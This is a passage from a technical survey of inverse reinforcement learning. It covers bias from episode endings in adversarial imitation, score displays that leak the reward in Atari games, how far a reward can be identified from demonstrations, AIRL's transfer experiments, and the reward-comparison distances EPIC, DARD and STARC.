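The reward formula hardly matters when episodes have a fixed length. When the robot can fall, learners trained with the GAIL reward match the expert, while those trained with the two rewards that can go negative achieve nothing. Wang took this as a reason to use the GAIL reward on typical control tasks, but the pattern suggests that its advantage depends on how these tasks end. But rewarding survival is not enough by itself. The reward exp(D) gives the learner at least 1 for every step, even one that looks nothing like the expert's, and it did poorly on all three tasks.

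### Giving the ending a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to pretend that an episode never ends. After a real ending, the learner enters an artificial "absorbing state" and stays there for ever. The expert's recordings get the same treatment, so the discriminator can learn whether ending the episode is typical of the expert. With discount factor γ, the return from the last real step becomes

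r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ),

where the old methods counted only the first term. If D is 0.5 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the GAIL reward makes this 0.69 + 68.6 = 69.3. Staying alive for ever is worth 0.69/0.01, which is also 69.3, so an untrained discriminator no longer favours either. Once it has trained, the absorbing state pays well if the expert finishes quickly and badly if the expert avoids ending the episode.

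The correction also mattered with human demonstrations. People used a virtual-reality headset and controller to record 600 demonstrations of two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching for a block and pushing one block next to another. The aim in both tasks was to finish quickly. A learner with the GAIL reward failed completely without the absorbing state but learned quickly with it.

Orsini and colleagues tested the correction on the five of their ten tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer. Without absorbing states, the GAIL reward did much better than the alternatives, but adding these states removed its advantage. They concluded that the uncorrected learners were responding largely to the bias in the reward instead of imitating the expert.

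This makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Ho and Ermon's GAIL used the positive reward on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, so its lead over behavioural cloning there may partly come from an incentive to stay upright that cloning lacked. That incentive cannot explain the whole lead, because the fixed reward took the Hopper learner only a third of the way to the expert's performance, and GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where the learner cannot change the length of an episode.

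### When an episode can end well or badly

A single absorbing state treats all episode endings alike, which is a problem when some of them are failures. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, using small grid worlds and an expert trained by PPO. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or a pool of lava ends the episode.

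| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ln D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| ln 0.5, with no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The third row shows how much the rule for ending an episode can reveal about the true reward. A learner given a constant penalty of 0.69 per step solved Empty every time without seeing a demonstration, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. A benchmark made of such tasks could not show whether a learner had imitated the expert or only learned to end episodes quickly.

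With an absorbing state, the learner opened the right door in GoToDoor 26% of the time, about as often as by chance. At γ = 0.99, the absorbing state's reward is weighted 99 times as heavily as the reward for the last real step, so the reward for finishing can outweigh the evidence that the agent opened the wrong door. The results come from only three training runs per method, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the algorithm, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

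They recommend the AIRL reward because it can penalise both loitering and a bad ending, but it scored zero on Hopper and Walker2d in Wang's experiments. None of the simple formulas suits every task, and a researcher who picks one to fit the task has to know whether it favours survival or speed, which is information about the true reward.

A more direct solution is to remove the informative endings. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called them a "subtle source of supervision". They learned rewards from comparisons between video clips, but the problem is the same. In their robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, and the learner had to infer this penalty from the comparisons. In Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when the game had restarted.

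Hiding the end-of-episode signal does not stop the environment from restarting, and it can make learning harder for reasons unrelated to the true reward. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an example from ordinary RL, using the algorithm A2C on a simple game called Catch. Hiding the signal reduced A2C's normalised score from 0.996 to 0.0007, and supplying an artificial signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992. So if an imitation method fails once the signal is hidden, the cause may not be the loss of information about the true reward.

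### Scores on the screen

Atari games usually display the score, so a network that takes the screen as input may be able to read the reward from it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the true reward from frames of an expert's play. They then blurred different parts of the screen to see which affected the prediction. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest.

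The difference is due to when each game updates the score. Seaquest updates it in the same frame as the reward, so the network can predict the reward just by detecting that the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display without retraining the networks, the Breakout predictions stayed correct, while the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

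These networks learned from the true reward, which IRL methods never receive, so the experiment doesn't show how often IRL methods use this shortcut. But they could use it, because an expert's recordings contain higher scores than a beginner's, and a discriminator could tell them apart by the digits. With T-REX, which learns from ranked episodes, a network could assign higher reward to frames with more digits in the score.

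This is why Brown and colleagues masked the score for T-REX. They also covered other displays that reveal progress, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider, the car's position in Enduro, and the oxygen meter and count of rescued divers in Seaquest. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their games, along with Beam Rider's ship count and Enduro's speedometer.

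It is unclear how much of the screen to cover. A Seaquest player needs the oxygen meter to know when to surface, and a person judging the play would look at it too. Covering the meter removes a clue to the true reward but also hides part of the task from the reward network. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing only the score display.

Researchers sometimes leave part of the true reward in the experiment on purpose, as Brown and colleagues did with the control penalty in their robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues instead removed the penalty for large torques from the true reward, because a person watching a video of the robot cannot see torques and so could not have taught the learner to limit them.

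## Does matching the expert's score show that its reward was recovered?

A learner that matches its expert's return has found a good policy, but it may have trained on a reward very different from the expert's. Suppose an agent faces two doors, with a goal behind the right one and an empty room behind the left. The true reward is 1 for being at the goal, so the expert always goes right. An IRL method learns a different reward from the expert's demonstrations, 1 for going right. A new agent trained on this reward also always goes right, so its normalised score is 1.

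If the rooms behind the doors are swapped, an agent retrained on the reward for going right still goes right, reaches the empty room and earns a true return of 0. An agent retrained on a reward for being at the goal goes left and earns 1. The original score could not distinguish the two rewards, although people often learn a reward so that they can use it when conditions change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from economics, where predicting the effect of a tax on financial trades requires knowing what investors want as well as how they trade now.

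### How many rewards fit one expert?

The simplest reward that fits any expert is a constant. If every step gives the same reward and episodes have a fixed length, all policies are equally good, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that an expert that always takes the best action fits any reward that is positive for the expert's action in each state and zero for the others. The reward for going right is one example.

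Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step for some function Φ of the state, is less obvious. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each Φ in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode is long or Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

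A soft-optimal expert narrows the possibilities. A constant reward would make it choose at random, and doubling the reward would make it more decisive, so its behaviour reveals the reward's scale if the temperature is known. But shaping remains undetectable. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy π soft-optimal with v as its value function:

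r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the temperature. In a task with 16 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 64 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 48, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The other 16 are free, one for each state. More demonstrations give a better estimate of π but no information about v.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a constant to the reward does not affect an agent retrained on it in fixed-length episodes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the ambiguity each data source leaves in the reward with the ambiguity each use of the reward can tolerate.

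### What GAIL and AIRL leave behind

GAIL trains its policy on a reward computed from the discriminator, so it might seem that researchers could keep the discriminator and reuse it. If D is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_expert(s, a) / ( ρ_expert(s, a) + ρ_learner(s, a) ),

where ρ is the occupancy measure. When the learner matches the expert, the two measures are equal, which is why D ends at 0.5 everywhere and the GAIL reward becomes a constant.

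In practice the match is never perfect, and the final discriminator can be a misleading reward. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, saved GAIL's discriminators throughout a training run on HalfCheetah and tested them on data from another agent as it learned the task from scratch. The final discriminator gave higher rewards to the agent's early, poor behaviour than to its later, good behaviour. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since by the end of the run the discriminator had long been trained only on good behaviour.

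AIRL's discriminator has a different form, exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), so f doesn't become constant. But when the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5, which means that exp(f) equals π and

f(s, a) = log π_expert(a|s).

For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, this is the advantage function, the soft value of an action minus the soft value of the state. An agent trained on it gets a higher reward for actions the expert chose more often, whatever those actions lead to.

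For example, suppose the expert in the two-door task is soft-optimal at a temperature of 1, with no discounting, and the episode ends in the room. Going right has a soft value of 1 and going left has a soft value of 0, so the expert goes right 73% of the time.

| Event | True reward | AIRL's state-action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going right | 0 | −0.31 |
| Going left | 0 | −1.31 |
| Being at the goal | 1 | 0 |
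| Being in the empty room | 0 | 0 |

AIRL's reward is higher for going right than for going left by exactly the correct amount, but it is zero for reaching the goal. It is the true reward after potential shaping, with Φ equal to the soft value of each state. This shaping moves the reward from the goal to the choice of door. A soft-optimal agent trained on this reward reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. After the swap, the agent still goes right 73% of the time, so it reaches the goal only 27% of the time.

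Shaping would be harmless here if the learned reward depended on the room the agent actually entered, because the shaping terms would still cancel after the swap. But a state-action reward depends only on the current room and the action. In training, going right always led to the goal, so the reward for going right includes the goal's value.

### A reward that cannot depend on the action

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues divided f into two parts:

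f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is the reward to keep, and h accounts for the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it can't reward the expert's choice of action directly. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant. In the two-door task, g would be 1 higher at the goal than elsewhere.

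More generally, they prove that a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy must equal the true reward up to a constant if the true reward is also state-only and the environment is "decomposable". An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to one another. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

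The links matter because the learned reward can differ from the true one only by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and this difference must be the same whichever action the agent takes. In a deterministic environment, all the states that can follow s must therefore have the same Φ. If links connect every state, Φ is the same everywhere and the difference is a constant.

The two-door task is not decomposable if the agent returns to the doors after each visit to a room. The doors lead only to rooms and the rooms lead only to the doors, so the doors are not linked to either room. A method could add 1 to the reward at the doors and subtract 1/γ from the reward in either room, and the changes would cancel on every visit. But an agent using this reward in a building where it could wait would stand at the doors forever, collecting 1 per step. Allowing the expert to wait during the original demonstrations would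 link all three states and rule out this reward.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that decomposability is not always enough to recover the reward, and replaces it with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. Decomposability can be insufficient when transitions are random. Suppose each door leads to either room with equal probability. The rooms count as linked, but the expert's choice of door doesn't show which room it prefers.

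The requirement that the true reward be state-only also excludes many standard tasks. In simulated robot tasks, the reward usually includes a penalty for large torques, which depends on the action. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward must depend only on the state to keep the same optimal policy under all possible dynamics, so a method with this guarantee loses some accuracy about such penalties.

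### AIRL's transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards still worked when the environment changed. Their smallest test used random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped advantage function. They then changed the transition probabilities and computed new policies from each learned reward. The policies from the state-only reward were optimal, but those from the state-action reward did only slightly better than random.

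In the second experiment, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. The route went around the left side of a wall in training and around the right side in the test. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the learner to follow the old route, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, the expert was a four-legged ant trained to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward had an average return of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8 when transferred directly to the altered ant.

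The difference between 130.3 and −58.8 is not entirely due to the learned reward, because the AIRL agent could practise with the disabled body and GAIL's policy could not. GAN-GCL, which classifies whole trajectories, is a fairer comparison because its rewards were also used to train new policies on the disabled ant. Those policies scored −44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one. But GAN-GCL had done badly even on the intact ant, so its failure may have little to do with transfer.

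The ant's movements are better evidence than the scores that the reward was recovered. The original expert ran sideways, but the new agent turned to face forwards and crawled on its two working legs. Since the expert had never moved this way, the reward must have captured something about moving forwards as well as the expert's gait. Training on the learned reward still produced only 41% of the return that training on the true reward did, and the experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward was partly wrong or just harder to optimise.

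### Attempts to repeat the ant result

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) introduced *f-IRL*, which adjusts a state-only reward until an agent trained on it visits the same states as the expert. They tested it on the disabled ant using Fu and colleagues' code and 16 trajectories from an expert trained with SAC. They also ran AIRL but "couldn't match the performance reported", so they copied AIRL's original score into their comparison. They copied GAIL's score too, but apparently the wrong one, since the −29.9 in their table is GAIL's score in the maze.

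AIRL also failed as an imitation method in Ni and colleagues' experiments. Even after extensive tuning, it scored at most 0.01 times the expert's return on Hopper, Walker2d and the ordinary Ant, and 0.19 times on HalfCheetah. Since it had not learned the original tasks, its failure to transfer is weak evidence about whether state-only rewards can transfer. Ni and colleagues had replaced TRPO with SAC as AIRL's RL algorithm, which may partly explain the low scores.

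Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same replacement and had more success at imitation. The adapted method learned to run with the intact ant, but its reward failed to train the disabled one. The method did solve the altered maze, though its results varied widely over ten runs. Arnob suggests that the changes to the ant's legs may have suited the original method, and wants tests with other changes to the body.

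Arnob also trained SAC agents on the true rewards, which gives another reference point for the disabled ant.

| What the disabled ant's policy learned from | Reported by | Return |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL's state-only reward | Fu and colleagues | 130.3 |
| f-IRL's reward | Ni and colleagues | 141.1 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL's reward | Ni and colleagues | 145.5 |
| True reward, using TRPO | Fu and colleagues | 315.5 |
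| True reward, using SAC | Arnob | 1,089 |

The success of f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL supports the idea that a state-only reward can transfer to the disabled ant, even if AIRL is an unreliable way to learn one. But the learned rewards look much weaker when compared with Arnob's agent. If the scores are on the same scale, 130.3 is only 12% of what an agent can achieve on the true reward. Ni and colleagues trained policies on their learned rewards with SAC, so the SAC result is the more appropriate comparison. f-IRL's best run, with up to 50 expert trajectories, reached 232.5, which is still only 21% of the SAC result.

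Luo and colleagues also had trouble with AIRL in tests that used PPO and changed the gravity. They trained policies on learned rewards for four simulated robots and checked how often the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction after an update. For state-only AIRL, the two returns agreed 29–61% of the time, depending on the robot, where chance would be about 50%. Luo and colleagues' own method, which averages discriminators saved throughout training and limits how much they can infer about the next state, reached 91–94%. They evaluated each reward on the policies trained with it, so the percentages do not compare the rewards on the same behaviour.

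A milder test is to train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward in the original environment. Policies trained this way on f-IRL's rewards achieved between 0.82 and 1.02 times the expert's return on the four standard robots. Passing this test rules out the constant reward that GAIL ends with, but it doesn't rule out a reward for going right, which works perfectly in the original layout and fails when the rooms are swapped.

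### Watching the expert in more than one environment

A state-only reward removes the ambiguity by assumption. Another approach is to collect demonstrations in several environments, with the expert pursuing the same reward in each. In the two-door task, let x be the expert's preference for going right as such, and let y be how much more it values the goal than the empty room. With the goal on the right, the soft-optimal expert goes right 73% of the time, which means that

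x + y = 1.

This equation fits a reward for going right (x = 1, y = 0), a reward for being at the goal (x = 0, y = 1) and any mixture of the two. After the swap, the expert goes right only 27% of the time, so

x − y = −1.

The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1. A deterministic expert's choices would show that y is larger than x in absolute value. That would rule out the reward for going right, but it wouldn't show how large either number is.

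Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two soft-optimal experts have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough, because the discount factor sets how much an expert values future rewards relative to immediate ones.

Rolland and colleagues gave a computable test for "sufficiently different". Each expert has an unknown value function with |S| numbers, one for each state, so two experts have 2|S| unknowns. Comparing the experts' policies gives one linear equation for each state and action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

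They also recovered the reward of a 100-square grid world from two experts, one whose moves went astray 20% of the time and one whose moves did so 40% of the time. Recovery also worked when the environment stayed the same and only the experts' discount factors differed.

No number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully if part of the environment changes regardless of what the agent does. In another of Rolland and colleagues' grid worlds, a wind blows the agent about. A reward of 1 whenever the wind blows north would not affect the behaviour of any expert or new agent, because none of them can change the wind. The reward can therefore still transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues state that any reward that fits the observed experts works in a new environment if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. With experts from four different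 wind patterns, the learned reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

These results assume that the experts' policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues note that if the equations from the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward. The choice of environments therefore matters.

### Choosing the next environment

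The active method of Villin and colleagues chooses environments during learning. It first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration should be most informative, gets one from the expert and updates the estimate.

The method measures how informative each environment is by calculating how much the optimal policy there would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the policy would not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part of the reward. In the two-door task, repeated demonstrations with the goal on the right make the estimate of x + y more precise but leave x − y unknown. The method would choose a demonstration with the rooms swapped because it would reveal the most.

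The same calculation limits how badly the learned reward can perform. After the initial phase, the loss in any available environment is, with high probability, at most

information still to be gained there × squared uncertainty of the estimate.

Choosing the environment that can still reveal the most about the reward reduces the largest of these bounds. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss then falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In an unfamiliar environment, some error may remain even with more demonstrations, because the expert's behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

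Their test on 1,000 unseen environments shows when the choice matters. The methods first received 100 demonstrations each of random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, and the table gives each method's largest loss. In the "evenly different" set, rewards learned in any one of the ten training environments transferred poorly to the others. In the "mixed" set, some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual.

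| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| IRL, ten environments in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| IRL, ten environments chosen actively | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With one environment, copying the policy transferred slightly better than learning the reward, even though the main reason to use IRL is that a reward should transfer. With ten evenly varied environments, IRL's loss fell by more than 80%, and actively choosing among them added almost no improvement. Active choice did help in the mixed set, where taking the environments in turn wasted demonstrations on redundant ones.

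The active results in the table come from a version that skipped the initial phase. That version did better than the full method, although the proof requires the phase. The method also needs a small, known set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to compute an optimal policy for every environment it uses. It is therefore not yet practical for a task like the disabled ant.

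### Why such designs need artificial experts

Changing the environment is often easy. Villin and colleagues mention that a robotics laboratory can alter an object's position, mass or friction without difficulty, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. A person might also need to practise in each new environment to perform well. With RL-trained experts, the researcher changes a few lines of the simulator's code and trains another agent.

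An artificial expert also makes it easier to satisfy the theory's assumptions. The theorems require the reward to stay the same across environments, which researchers can guarantee by training every agent on the same reward function. A person may start to care about different things when the task changes, such as avoiding effort if the new task is tiring. Researchers can also train one agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and another with 0.99, which they can't do with people.

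Researchers have to train the expert again in each environment, or at least include all the environments in its training. The theorems assume that the expert acts optimally for its reward wherever it is observed, and an agent trained in only one environment may not act optimally in others. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the relocated coins. In the two-door task, an agent trained only with the goal on the right might keep going right after the swap. The equations would then be x + y = 1 and x − y = 1. These don't contradict each other, so an IRL method would return a reward for going right and none for reaching the goal.

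## How can a learned reward be compared directly with the true one?

Researchers who train their own expert know the exact reward it was trained on, so they can check a learned reward against it. Subtracting one from the other is not enough, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rewards favour the same policies. Doubling a reward changes its numbers but not the best policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also note in *STARC* that two rewards can be almost identical numerically and rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that barely differ at any step, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

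How closely the learned reward must match the true one depends on its intended use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes measures of increasing strictness. The weakest tests only whether the best action under the learned reward also does well under the true one. A stricter measure compares the Boltzmann-rational policies the two rewards produce, and the strictest compares the values themselves.

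### Training a new agent on the learned reward

The usual test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch and measure that agent's true return. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that on HalfCheetah this test is harder to pass than a test of the policy that trained on the reward while it was being learned. They learned rewards from comparisons between clips of that policy's behaviour, using the true reward to simulate a person's answers.

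When McKinney and colleagues gave this policy more practice between comparisons, its own return rose, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse. Nearly all the clips showed high-scoring behaviour when the policy had 8 million steps of practice in total, but they showed a wide range of behaviour when it had 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network overfitted to good behaviour and so was a poor guide for a new agent, which starts by moving at random. They saw no significant trend of this kind in a small task with a finite set of states.

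Demonstrations from a well-trained expert are an extreme case of such data because they contain only good behaviour. Adversarial methods also train on the learner's early attempts, but the discriminator can forget these by the end of training. The settings that produce the best imitator may not produce the best reward, as Silue and colleagues observed for α, the weight on behavioural cloning in Hybrid-AIRL.

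A poor result in the retraining test can mean that the reward is wrong or that the new training run failed. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a Bouncing Balls task, in which an agent has to reach a goal without touching the balls moving around it. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 9.6, while agents trained on a shaped version of it averaged 12.0. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the gap comes entirely from how easy each is to learn from. Judged by these scores alone, the true reward would wrongly appear less accurate than the shaped one.

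Training another agent on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, shows what the algorithm can achieve, but a correct learned reward can still be harder to optimise than the true one. The length of training can matter too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) learns a correction to a flawed reward, then retrains policies on the corrected reward with new random seeds and for longer than before. The policies stayed near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but the paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as the repair used.

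A good result can mislead as well, as the reward for going right did in the two-door task.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that requires no training, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward R into a canonical form that is the same for every shaped version of R:

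C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The lower-case letters describe one particular transition. S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently, and E averages over them. Suppose someone shapes R by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average of Φ over the random states. The four terms then change as follows:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
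|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The changes add up to zero, so the canonical form stays the same.

EPIC then samples transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to a distance:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance ranges from 0, when the correlation is 1, to 1, when the correlation is −1. If ρ = 0.92, the distance is √0.04 = 0.2. Uncorrelated rewards, with ρ = 0, are about 0.71 apart. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the EPIC distance either.

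The EPIC distance can reveal differences between rewards that retraining misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid that have the same best route if every move succeeds. One includes a penalty of 4 for falling off a "cliff". If the agent is likely to slip, its best policy under that reward is to take another row and accept a penalty of 1. Retraining on the grid without slipping could make the rewards look equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. EPIC is also faster than retraining. On a simple control task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas training policies with PPO would have taken over four hours.

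Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and is large if either optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound is loose. If the true reward is always 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.2 gives a bound of at least 320, but no two policies' returns can differ by more than 200. The case for EPIC therefore depends mainly on how well it predicts the results of retraining.

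### What EPIC showed about AIRL's rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested this in the maze from the original AIRL study, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained nine PPO agents on the true reward, took the best as the expert and gave AIRL 100,000 steps of its behaviour. For comparison, they also fitted one network directly to the true reward and trained another on preferences generated from the true reward. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true one, measured in the original maze, and the true returns of the policies.

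| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, so both versions would have passed an ordinary imitation benchmark. But new agents trained on either learned reward failed, even in the original maze. The EPIC distances were consistent with this failure and also predicted which rewards would fail after the wall moved.

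The result for state-only AIRL conflicts with the original study, in which the reward it learned carried over to an altered maze. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation with mostly default settings, and they aimed to evaluate distances, not reward-learning algorithms. The experiment is therefore better evidence about EPIC than about AIRL. But it was a fairly easy test of EPIC, since the good rewards were at least seven times closer to the true one than the bad rewards.

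### DARD: avoid impossible transitions

EPIC computes the canonical form by pairing random states, so it needs rewards for transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A network that learned its reward from real movements was not trained on such transitions, so its output for them could be any number.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

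C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's, and the shaping still cancels. The last term can still pair a state with one that can't follow it, but the two are usually close together.

In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues fitted a network to the shaped true reward. New agents trained on the network averaged 12.0, the same as agents trained on the shaped reward itself. The network's distance from the true reward was 0.03 under DARD but 0.69 under EPIC, almost as large as the EPIC distance for an unrelated reward. The researchers had given the networks in this task an input designed to go wrong on impossible jumps, so EPIC's failure is partly a result of their design.

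They did not do this in Reacher, the robot-arm task, but EPIC still ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. With transitions from a random policy, it put the reward learned from preferences at a distance of 0.17 from the true reward and the fitted reward at 0.18, although agents trained on them averaged 33 and 82. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.06 and 0.05, but the small gap did not reflect how much worse the agents trained on the preference-learned reward performed.

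DARD mostly compares noise when all the states within one step have nearly the same reward, as happens if the reward is the distance to a goal and the time steps are short. Wulfe and colleagues found that it did poorly for this reason in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. They tested no rewards from IRL, although they used a PPO expert as one source of transitions.

### STARC: tie the distance to regret

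Skalse and colleagues criticise both distances. They prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically, and they point out that DARD comes with no limit on regret. Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version begins by calculating

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

where S′ is the next state and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is how much better action a is than that policy's average choice. This removes shaping, and it also removes differences that average out. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one room and 0 in the other is worth the same to an agent choosing that action as a reward of 1 in both. STARC then rescales each result to a standard size and measures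 how far apart they are.

Skalse and colleagues define regret more broadly than Gleave and colleagues do, as the true return lost by switching from any policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. They prove that the largest such loss, as a share of the range of possible returns, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions.

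They also compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for STARC. A STARC distance that measured size differently reached 0.87. Changing how EPIC measures size had a much larger effect, lowering its correlation to 0.05 in one case.

STARC is harder to calculate accurately in a large task. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but a researcher could not have told from 0.90 alone that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

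The choice between these distances also depends on where the reward will be used. Suppose that, in the two-door task, the true reward is 1 for arriving at the goal and the learned reward is 1 for going right. With the goal on the right, STARC gives a distance of 0 because the two rewards rank all policies identically. If a researcher recalculates STARC with the rooms swapped, it treats the two rewards as opposites. EPIC gives a distance of 0 if the sample contains only transitions that the original layout allows. If all four combinations of door and room are equally common in the sample, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. EPIC can therefore show that a learned reward may fail in a new environment without anyone specifying that environment, but only by relying on the reward for transitions that the learner never saw.

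### States the expert never visits

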